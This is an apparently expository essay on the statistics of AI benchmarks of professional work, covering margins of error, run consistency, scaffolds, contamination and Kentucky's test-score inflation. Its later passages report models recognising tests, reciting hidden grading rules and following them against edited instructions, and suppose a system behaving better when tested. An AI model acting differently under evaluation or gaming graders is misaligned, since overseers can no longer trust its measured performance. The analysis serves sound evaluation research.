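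Testers often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n to get a margin of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this margin is valid for generalised accuracy (accuracy on the larger population of questions) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed questions). The choice between the two can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

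Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower margins of error. The added precision comes from further assumptions about how abilities and difficulties are distributed, which a tester has to check.

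The regression also separates variation within questions from variation between them. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add new questions to the table set, while repeated attempts would help more on the logic set.

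A third result bears on how testers choose tasks. GPQA-Diamond's question writers had labelled the questions by difficulty, from hard undergraduate level up to expert level. The median difficulty for the 22 models was almost the same at every level, although chemistry questions were clearly harder for them than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. None of the questions is easy, so the labels also cover a narrow range, which would weaken any relationship between the labels and difficulty for the models.

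Examiners of people routinely rely on such labels. If a trainee can handle a complicated estate, they assume she can handle a simple one and leave simple estates out of the test. The NIST result is a reason to check that assumption before applying it to a model. Some human measures of difficulty may still apply to models. In GDPval, models' win rates fell steadily as tasks took experts longer.

### Consistency between runs

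Researchers can retest a model on the same tasks as often as they like, which they seldom do with people. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton had agents attempt tasks from two benchmarks five times each. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and each has a short factual answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

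A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the developer allowed this, which should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The results still varied, which they attribute to technical causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

If p is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded, the task's consistency score is

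(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency score on a task attempted five times is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. The team then averages the scores over tasks. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt would average 0.20, not zero. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is capable, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

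The first results covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They came from more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave consistency scores from 30% to 75%. Readers then found a mistake in the preprint's calculation, so those scores are best treated as provisional. In the corrected version, which covers 15 models released up to mid-2026, consistency is still low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

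Two systems with the same average score can differ a great deal in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. Suppose a firm has 200 tax files, and each system writes a sound memo for 60% of them. System A always fails on the same 80 files, while System B has a 40% chance of failing on any file. Running A again doesn't help, but if the firm can work out what those 80 files have in common, it can give such files to an accountant. It can't do that with B, but it can run B three times on each file. If the attempts are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one memo is sound, though someone still has to recognise which one.

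A single run of the benchmark can't distinguish A from B. Estimating generalised accuracy also requires a different design for each. Five attempts at each file are no more informative than one for A, but all of B's variance is within tasks, so five attempts at 40 files are as informative as one attempt at 200. Human test takers presumably fall somewhere between, as the pupils with the sow bugs and paper towels did, but nobody can test a pupil five times under identical conditions to check.

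### Prompts, tools and settings as facets

A trainee brings her own habits to an examination, including whether she checks her work before handing it in. With a language model, whoever sets up the test determines much of this behavior through the prompt, the tools and the settings. These could have been different, so they are facets in the same sense as tasks and raters.

In GDPval, the prompt that removed GPT-5's black squares also raised its win rate by five percentage points. That was more than the gain from replacing o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with GPT-5. In the paper's cost analysis, which doesn't count ties as wins, GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons and o3 won 35.2%. The prompt's instructions were general, but they were more detailed than most people would write when asking a chatbot for a memo. They banned a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, limited the covering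 message to four sentences, and set out five checks to carry out before submitting.

Both o3 and GPT-5 did better when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The team ran Claude through Anthropic's own app so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. This gave each model a fair chance to do its best, but the published win rates apply to each model with its app or tools, not to the model alone.

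A task's wording can affect a model's performance even when the meaning stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times the way people really type, with abbreviations and small mistakes. Most leading models did almost as well on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, while on an open-ended question it can lead an agent to run a different search. If so, scores on professional deliverables should be more sensitive to wording than scores on most tests with a fixed answer. The same agents handled simulated server errors well.

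Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used generalisability theory to measure how much test results depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and turns its output into actions. Their main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has results for 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. The scaffold's contribution is part of what the test measures if the tester wants to rank combinations of model and scaffold, but a scaffold that happens to suit one model is a source of error if the aim is to rank models.

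For combinations of model and scaffold, the coefficients on the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, far above the conventional 0.80. For models, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest was for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing that already had 300 tasks. Adding unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153, because they would all repeat the same pairings of models with scaffolds. On any of the nine benchmarks, extra tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10. Using a single model judge limits the gain from extra tasks in the same way.

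Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings would match between two scaffolds. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and few models had been run with every scaffold. The range of plausible values for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The coefficients for combinations are very high partly because the models ranged from weak to strong, so they don't show that the leaderboard can separate its top three.

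Whether a tester should vary the scaffold and prompt depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A firm that has already chosen its software and written its prompt should test exactly that combination. If the firm's forty accountants will each write their own prompts, the tester should sample prompts from people like them and count the differences in score as error. If the question is the best a model can do, perhaps because someone fears what it might do, the tester should search for the prompt that produces its best performance. The scores from these three tests could easily differ by more than the five points in GDPval.

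### A small family of test takers

The 150 riflemen tested by the Marine Corps were separate people who represented a much larger force. AI testers usually compare a handful of systems, many of which are related. Four of the seven models in GDPval's first results came from OpenAI. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Many were modified copies of a few base models, so the effective number of test takers was much smaller than 4,000, and statistics that treated the entries as independent looked more precise than they were.

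Having few test takers makes it hard to estimate a generalisability coefficient. If the test takers are independent and their abilities follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of an estimated variance is about √[2/(n − 1)], before adding any error from the tasks. This is 12% for 150 riflemen and 58% for seven systems, and higher still if the systems are related. A tester with seven systems therefore can't say with much confidence whether five tasks or fifteen would be enough to rank them. This problem doesn't affect an estimate of one system's average, because its margin of error depends on how that system's results vary from task to task.

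### Whether skills go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of human test scores. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If models' skills are correlated in the same way, a good result on the sampled tasks is some evidence that a model will do well on tasks the tester left out.

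By this measure, models look even more uniform than people. For 19 models and five well-known benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75%. The pattern also appears on tasks without fixed answers. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains, and removing a domain barely changed the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two on mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

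Part of this agreement comes from mixing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 does badly on nearly everything and one from 2025 does well. Suppose a model's score on a test is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on its release date, with a standard deviation of 2, and one peculiar to that model and test, with a standard deviation of 1. Two such tests have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, but zero among models released at the same time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason.

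Krakauer tried to avoid the problem by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80% in the next period, and 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer interprets the decline as the beginning of specialisation. But the last group has only four models, and with four benchmarks the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were pure noise. The fall to 64% is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, though it is a reason to repeat the analysis with more models.

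Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a less dominant first component, which captured about half the variance in a broader and more recent collection of benchmarks. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, gave high scores to models that were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

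Other studies differ on how many separate abilities models have. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to benchmark collections that are too narrow and to changes in the models tested. Both problems also arise in tests of people.

More basically, a general factor is weak evidence about individual tasks because each benchmark score is an average over many questions, which hides much of the unevenness in performance. The formula for the reliability of several raters' average also gives the correlation between two sets of questions. If results on two single questions correlate at only 0.02, success on one barely predicts success on the other, yet two sets of 200 questions correlate at 0.80. Doctors' results on two cases might correlate at 0.2, in which case two ten-case examinations would correlate at 0.71, about the same as the median that Epoch AI found for models. High correlations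 between benchmarks are therefore compatible with the strong test-taker-by-task interactions that researchers found in people, and don't justify using fewer tasks.

*NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, organizes its tasks into categories, subcategories, templates and individual instances of each template. The category accounted for between 1.5% and 7.7% of the variance in scores, while differences between instances of the same template accounted for a median of 56.7%. Some of that is presumably chance, and some reflects instances that are harder for every agent. Still, an average score for a category would be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed on the next task in it.

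Correlations also concern only the order of the systems. If ten systems come in exactly the same order on tax memos and on telephone calls with worried clients, the correlation is perfect, even if all ten write excellent memos and handle the calls badly. With people, employers know from long experience roughly how well someone who passes the accountancy examinations will deal with clients. That experience doesn't transfer to models, whose strengths are distributed differently. Most people do well on abstract visual puzzles and very badly on graduate-level science questions, and for many models it has been the other way round.

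Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI considers the pattern in Claude's results slight evidence for the contingent world.

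The difference matters most for tasks that the tester didn't sample. If the deep explanation is right, a system that writes good memos about home offices, depreciation and foreign income will probably also handle a topic the test left out. If the contingent one is right, the tester also has to ask whether any developer had a reason to work on that topic, and the system may do far worse than its average on an obscure area of tax law. The existing evidence fits a mixture of the two. It supports the prediction that a system with a clear lead on many varied benchmarks will usually also lead on a new, varied one, but it gives much less support to claims about a particular duty that the test left out.

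A broad claim about a model is safer if the tasks come from several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, for ranking models across diverse agent tasks, a fixed number of tasks from one benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.44, while the same number spread over nine benchmarks would give 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each would have given a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144. Their pooled estimates also agreed better than simple averages did with rankings on four outside benchmarks, though each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models. The gain from spreading tasks is evidence that models have uneven profiles, since the choice of benchmark wouldn't matter if models had no strengths peculiar to one.

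### What five tasks per occupation can show

Patwardhan and colleagues publish a chart of GDPval win rates by occupation, each based on the open set's five tasks. Suppose that a system's true win rate for accountants is 50%, ignoring ties, and that each task gives one clear result. The standard error of its measured win rate is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other parts of GDPval. It treats the tasks as independent random draws, and the last column is 1.96 times the standard error.

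| Tasks | Number | Standard error | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation, open set | 5 | 22 points | 44 points |
| One sector, open set | about 25 | 10 points | 20 points |
| One occupation, full set | 30 | 9 points | 18 points |
| All occupations, open set | 220 | 3.4 points | 7 points |

The 95% margin is only a rough guide for five tasks, but an exact calculation also gives a wide range. If the system wins three of the five, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even if it wins all five, its true rate could plausibly be just below 50%.

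The standard error of 22 points is an upper limit. With three attempts at each task and three gradings of each attempt, a model's average for an occupation is based on 45 verdicts. The standard error would be about 7 points if those verdicts depended only on luck in the attempts and the grading, and 22 if each task always produced the same verdict, so the actual figure is somewhere in between.

With errors of this size, a chart of 44 occupations will show striking differences even if the system performs equally well in all of them. If the errors are at their upper limit and the system's true win rate is exactly half in every occupation, it would be expected to win at least four of the five tasks in about eight occupations and at most one in another eight. A reader could easily mistake the first group for jobs that AI is about to take over and the second for jobs that are safe.

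Patwardhan and colleagues note that all the models had low win rates in some occupations. This agreement makes bad luck for a single model a less likely explanation, but all the models were given the same five tasks and compared with the same five human deliverables. If those tasks were unusually hard, or one of the experts unusually good, every model would do badly, regardless of how it would do on the occupation's other tasks.

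A better estimate for one occupation also uses the results from the others. If d is the standard deviation of the system's true win rates across occupations, and e the standard error for one occupation, the occupation's own result should get a weight of

d² / (d² + e²)

and the system's overall average should get the rest. Suppose that d is 10 points and e is 22.4. The weight is then one sixth. A system that wins 80% of the five accounting tasks and 50% of all tasks would have an estimated win rate of 55% for accountants. With 30 accounting tasks, the weight would rise to 0.55 and the estimate to 66%.

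The right weight therefore depends on how uneven the system's skills are, and the open set is too small to show that. If the system were equally good in every occupation, chance alone would give its 44 measured win rates a standard deviation of about 22.4 points. If its true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured standard deviation would be 24.5. With 44 occupations, the measured value can easily be off by 2.4 points, more than the gap between the two cases. With the full set's 30 tasks per occupation, the two standard deviations would be 9.1 and 13.5 points and the error only about one point, so a tester could tell even skills from uneven ones.

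## When developers train models on similar tasks

All these margins of error are valid only if nobody has prepared the system for the tasks in the test. A tester who draws forty tax files at random from a cabinet of 1,000 can treat the system's results on them as typical of the other 960, because a random draw doesn't favour files that suit the system. If the developer has trained the system on those forty files, its results on them reveal little about the rest of the cabinet. The usual formula will still give a small margin of error, but the true average for the cabinet may lie far outside it.

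### Leaked tasks, look-alikes and settings

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of recent models, distinguishes leaks, where a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data, from training on similar examples that the developer has written or collected. A leak lets a system recall an answer instead of working it out. This raises its average on the sampled tasks but raises its average on other tasks of the same kind much less or not at all, so the sample result doesn't generalise to those tasks. A larger test helps only if the extra tasks haven't leaked too.

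Suppose instead that the developer never sees the forty files, but pays accountants to write 5,000 similar ones and trains the system on those. The system should then do as well on the rest of the cabinet as on the test, so generalisation holds. Extrapolation is at risk, though, if every practice file is complete, as every test file is. The system may then learn to write a polished memo from whatever it receives and never ask about missing facts, such as a flat the client forgot to mention.

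A developer can also inflate a score without any training, by trying many prompts or settings on the test and reporting the best result. In the earlier example, with 220 tasks and one attempt at each, luck in the attempts alone gave a standard error of about 2.1 points. If a developer tries ten equally good prompts, the best result will overstate the winning prompt's score by about 3.2 points on average, and with a hundred prompts by about 5.3. Running the winning prompt again on the same tasks removes this bias, but the prompt may still happen to suit those tasks. The developer therefore needs one set of tasks for choosing the prompt and another for reporting the score.

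Practising for a test is not always a problem, as McClelland's example of the driving test shows. Training on similar tasks is real learning to the extent that the improvement carries over to work without the test's peculiarities. Suppose a system succeeds on 40% of the test's memos and 40% of a firm's ordinary tax work. After training on similar memos, it succeeds on 70% of the test's memos and 55% of the ordinary work, so half of the improvement has carried over. The system is now better at the firm's work, but its test score overstates that performance by 15 points. A rival that succeeds on 60% of both would be the better choice for the firm, although it ranks lower on the test.

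How much of a gain in test scores carries over to real work depends on what the practice tasks have in common with the test. Most of the gain should carry over if they cover the full range of tax work, including incomplete files and difficult clients, but little of it will if they share only the test's layout and the wording that earns points on its rubric.

### Kentucky's tests in the 1990s

Teachers face the same temptation when their schools' standing depends on a test. In 1992 Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied heavily on open-ended questions and portfolios. The state paid rewards to schools whose scores rose enough and threatened sanctions against those whose scores fell. A sample of Kentucky's pupils also took a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP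 because low scores had no consequences for them.

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two tests. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough for the average pupil of 1994 to have outscored roughly 77% of the pupils of 1992. Reading scores on NAEP fell slightly over the same period. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on KIRIS were about four times as large. By this comparison, around a quarter of the improvement in mathematics carried over to NAEP, and none of the improvement in reading did.

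According to Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*, Kentucky designed its test to measure aspects of proficiency similar to those NAEP measures. This makes it less likely that NAEP missed real learning because the two tests covered different material. Teachers' accounts also point to inflation. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers had changed their teaching broadly as well as drilling for the test. The teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

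Reading may have improved later. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but Lauress Wise notes in an analysis of those results that the share of pupils excluded from the average had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would cut the gain from 5.9 points to about 3.8. With a standard error of 2.1, the gain would no longer be clearly different from zero.

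Kentucky's reading scores are also an extreme case. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison of 26 states in which gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005. Kentucky's gap in reading, also over two years, was almost ten times as large.

KIRIS is still the closest precedent for AI benchmarks of professional work, because it shows that open-ended tasks don't prevent score inflation. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that inflation requires some predictability in a test's content, format, style or scoring, and an open-ended test can be predictable in all of these. Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the test to the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation either, because a teacher can drill the particular way the test presents a worthwhile skill.

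The consequences attached to a test can therefore change what its scores mean. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, credit Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that validity evidence gathered when a test's stakes are low is inadequate once they are high. GDPval's first results came from models released before OpenAI published any of the benchmark's tasks, so they can't establish what the same score means for a model whose developer has had a year to prepare.

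### Scores on public and fresh tasks

In a small experiment, *CoEval* (2026) separated memorization from learning by training a small open model on 200 public science questions, then testing it on those questions and on 100 new ones of the same kind.

| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after training | 100% | 74% |
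| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The trained model beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions but lost to it on the fresh ones. Still, training raised its score on the fresh questions by 21 points, more than half of its 37.5-point gain on the public ones. Training on the test's own questions therefore taught the model something that helped on new ones, though part of this may have been how to answer in the right form. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 100 fresh questions.

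A leak can raise a model's scores without making them suspiciously high, so anyone who sees only the scores could easily mistake its effect for that of much more training on ordinary examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. When the researchers instead trained it on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of every benchmark question, it averaged 53.3%, but it reached only 40% on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave a higher average, 61.2%, though the model with the leaked questions did better on two of the six benchmarks.

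Some recent leaks are severe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and once reproduced a spelling mistake. It recited 96.3% of HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

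The researchers then counted every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four. This rule is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a memorised problem without relying on memory. On GSM8K, the rule cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions were still eligible for credit, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly. If those questions hadn't leaked and were as hard as the rest, ERNIE would have scored about 86% on the whole benchmark without the leak. The true figure could be lower, because some of them may have leaked without ERNIE reciting them.

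HumanEval and GSM8K have short answers that have been public for years. A panel-scored task requires a much longer deliverable, but a leaked rubric could be nearly as useful as a leaked answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line and hidden programs check the results. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden program checks. A model judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A musician might guess conventional vocal ranges, but guessing doesn't easily explain why the newer model stated hidden rules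 more often.

Evidence about training on similar tasks is harder to interpret. The same researchers ran two agents on 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, and on versions of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may be overfitted to specific benchmarks. DeepSWE's tasks probably haven't leaked widely, because Epoch AI says that their writers created them from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects. But the altered tasks may be harder. To rule this out, a tester would need results on both versions from people, or from a model that nobody could have prepared for the originals. The two agents' losses differ by only 2.5 points, too little to show that one had overfitted more than the other.

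Other evidence is more reassuring. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the abilities of 47 model configurations separately from public and private tasks. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public tasks. This is good evidence against a large advantage for any one model, but weaker evidence against an advantage that all the models share, because a statistical method that estimates difficulty from the same results would treat a shared advantage as a sign that the public tasks were easier. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier findings that inflated scores need not change the order of a leaderboard. Inflated scores may therefore still help a firm choose between systems, even if they mislead a firm that needs to know whether the best system is good enough.

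Developers could prepare a model for GDPval in all the ways discussed here. They have had access to its public tasks, which GDPval-AA also uses, since September 2025. Companies also produce similar tasks. For example, Snorkel AI publishes GDPval+, a set of original occupational tasks written by experts, with longer projects and several rounds of drafting. Snorkel AI presents it as an evaluation tool, but developers could equally well use such tasks for training. If the tasks teach a model to revise a draft after criticism, the model gains a skill that clients want.

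OpenAI could check whether scores on the public tasks are inflated by comparing them with scores on the 1,100 tasks it has kept private. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison needs a baseline, which models released before September 2025 could provide. If newer models do much better on the public tasks relative to the private ones than those earlier models did, the likely reason is leaks or settings chosen using the public tasks. This check wouldn't detect training on similar tasks, which should raise both scores.

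### Private sets and replacement tasks

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects private and have published the other ten as examples. None of the 240 descriptions can be found through a search engine. Incomplete versions of some human deliverables are online, so Mazeika and colleagues also list websites to block. Otherwise, an agent that can browse during a test might find an answer that was never in its training data.

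This secrecy makes the benchmark harder to criticise. Outsiders can't check whether the 230 projects are representative, or whether a brief is unfair. Ten public projects are also too few for a useful comparison with the private ones, because for an agent that passes 15.8% of projects, the standard error on ten is about 12 percentage points. When a tester runs a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the tasks. A contract can forbid training on them, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply.

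*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping a test set private prevents only one kind of score inflation. Mazeika and colleagues paid only about $22,500 for the past projects they collected. A developer could hire freelancers from the same marketplace and collect thousands of similar projects to train on, without seeing any of the private ones.

Testers can also replace tasks regularly, so that preparing for the old ones soon stops helping. Since the new tasks may be harder or easier, examination boards often keep some tasks from one version to the next and use them to make scores comparable. Suppose last year's systems averaged 50% on these common tasks, and this year's average 60% on them but 50% on the new ones. The tester would conclude that systems have improved by ten points and that the new tasks are harder. If the common tasks leaked during the year, the systems may not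 have improved at all, so these tasks need the most protection.

AI testers can run last year's system on the new tasks and compare it directly with this year's, if the developer still offers the old version. Schools can't do this, because last year's pupils have changed since. The main drawback is the price. At GDPval's rates, 220 new human deliverables would cost about $79,000 in wages, and having an expert review one old system's work on each task would add about $19,000. *Uncheatable Eval* refreshes its test much more cheaply by measuring how well base models compress newly published text. This requires no expert judges, but it is far from a direct test of whether a model can write a tax memo that is fit to send.

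A public body can test many developers' models on hidden tasks. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which researchers supply a task and unpublished data, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tests, but it began with three tests and results from one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that all three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and that NIST warns early results may not predict performance in all real-world uses. AITE does not yet test professional deliverables that need an expert panel to score them. If it later does, developers who know what kind of task to expect will still be able to train on similar ones.

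A model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently even if the tasks were kept hidden. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and newer models may well do better. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a later audit of Kimi K3.1 by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), which used a benchmark that the model apparently knew. The model stated hidden grading rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted one of those rules, the model still followed the old rule. An accountant's client would not want a system that ignores an instruction because the request resembles a test. A system might also check its citations more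 carefully when it detects a test than when it works for a client, and a panel that sees only the test memos could not discover this.

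## From test scores to real work

Suppose a developer has kept its model away from the test and anything like it, the sample of tasks is large, and the accountants mark without error. The average score then measures how well the system writes tax memos under test conditions. A firm that wants to use the system still has to extrapolate from those conditions to its own office. Researchers have much less evidence about this step than about tasks and raters, because they have to follow the work beyond the test to get it.

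### What test conditions leave out

In an office, a client may write only that she now works from home and is worried about her taxes. The accountant has to find out that her question is about her rent, notice that the lease is missing, and call her for it. A colleague may remember something about the client that affects the answer. When the client reads the memo, she may point out that she moved in June, and the accountant revises it. Someone then signs the tax return, and someone pays if the tax authority rejects the deduction two years later. In a standard test, the tester states the question and supplies the complete file. The system consults nobody and submits one version, and no client is affected if the memo is wrong.

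Some of these omissions make the test easier than the job, but others make it harder. Suppose a system writes a sound memo from 90% of complete files, but with real clients it first has to identify the right question, which it does 80% of the time, and then get the missing facts, which it also does 80% of the time. If a failure at any step ruins the job, it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, of jobs. But if comments from an accountant let it repair half of its failures, its success rate rises to 79%. A test that leaves out the vague clients and the helpful accountant could overstate or understate how often the system would succeed at the job.

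Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's requests are precise and allow only one attempt. Still, its graders considered 89% of the requests in the open set well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8% underspecified. This is good evidence that the wording is realistic. But the experts who wrote the requests based them on work they had already done, so they knew which facts would turn out to matter, and a client often doesn't know that.

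The same team tested GPT-5 with less guidance by rewriting GDPval's requests to omit details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new requests averaged 42% of the original length. Experts graded GPT-5's work on them and found it worse than on the originals, mainly because the model struggled to work out the context. The team used an earlier version of the open set, so these win rates aren't comparable with the published ones.

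The result makes it likely that GDPval's scores are too high for jobs with vague instructions, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error. GPT-5 could not ask anyone for clarification, so the experiment tested only how well it could search the files and guess. The comparison was probably also unfair to GPT-5. If the human deliverables were the original ones, the professionals who produced them knew exactly what the task required, and GPT-5 lost marks for missing requirements that only they had seen. Professionals given the short requests would have done worse too. Testing whether models handle vagueness worse than professionals do would require giving the short requests to both.

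### Whether different tests agree

A tester who can't observe real work can at least test the same capability in several ways. If the results agree, they probably don't depend on the quirks of one test, but all the tests may still leave out the same part of the job.

In 1993, Shavelson and colleagues compared four ways of measuring the performance of 186 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades. The pupils investigated what was inside sealed electrical boxes and which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Experts watched them work, raters scored their notebooks, and the pupils also did a computer simulation and answered short written questions. The average correlation between methods was 0.42. Observation and notebook scores correlated most strongly, at 0.84 for the boxes and 0.71 for the bugs.

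The researchers concluded that the methods might measure different aspects of achievement. Their variance components suggest another explanation. With p for pupils, t for tasks and m for methods, the figure of 0.42 comes from

var(p) / [var(p) + var(pt)/2 + var(pm) + var(ptm,e)/2] = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.35 + 0.14 + 0.65)

The term var(pm) measures how much some pupils do consistently better by one method than by another. At 0.14, it is the smallest of the four. The two larger error terms are divided by the number of tasks, which was only two. The same components would give a correlation of 0.71 with ten tasks and 0.86 with unlimited tasks. These estimates are rough because they come from two tasks, but the group's 1999 reanalysis reached a similar conclusion.

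The methods differed more in their average scores. Out of six points, the same pupils averaged 3.90 in the simulations, 3.35 when experts watched them, 3.21 in their notebooks and 1.85 on the short written questions. A school with enough tasks could use almost any of these methods to rank its pupils, but its conclusion about whether they could carry out an investigation would depend heavily on the method.

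Two tests can also rank AI systems in nearly the same order but give them very different scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index. The team set the judge's threshold to match the human raters' pass rate of about 3% on work by four earlier systems. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human raters passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Yet it ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

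### Why scores on professional work differ so much

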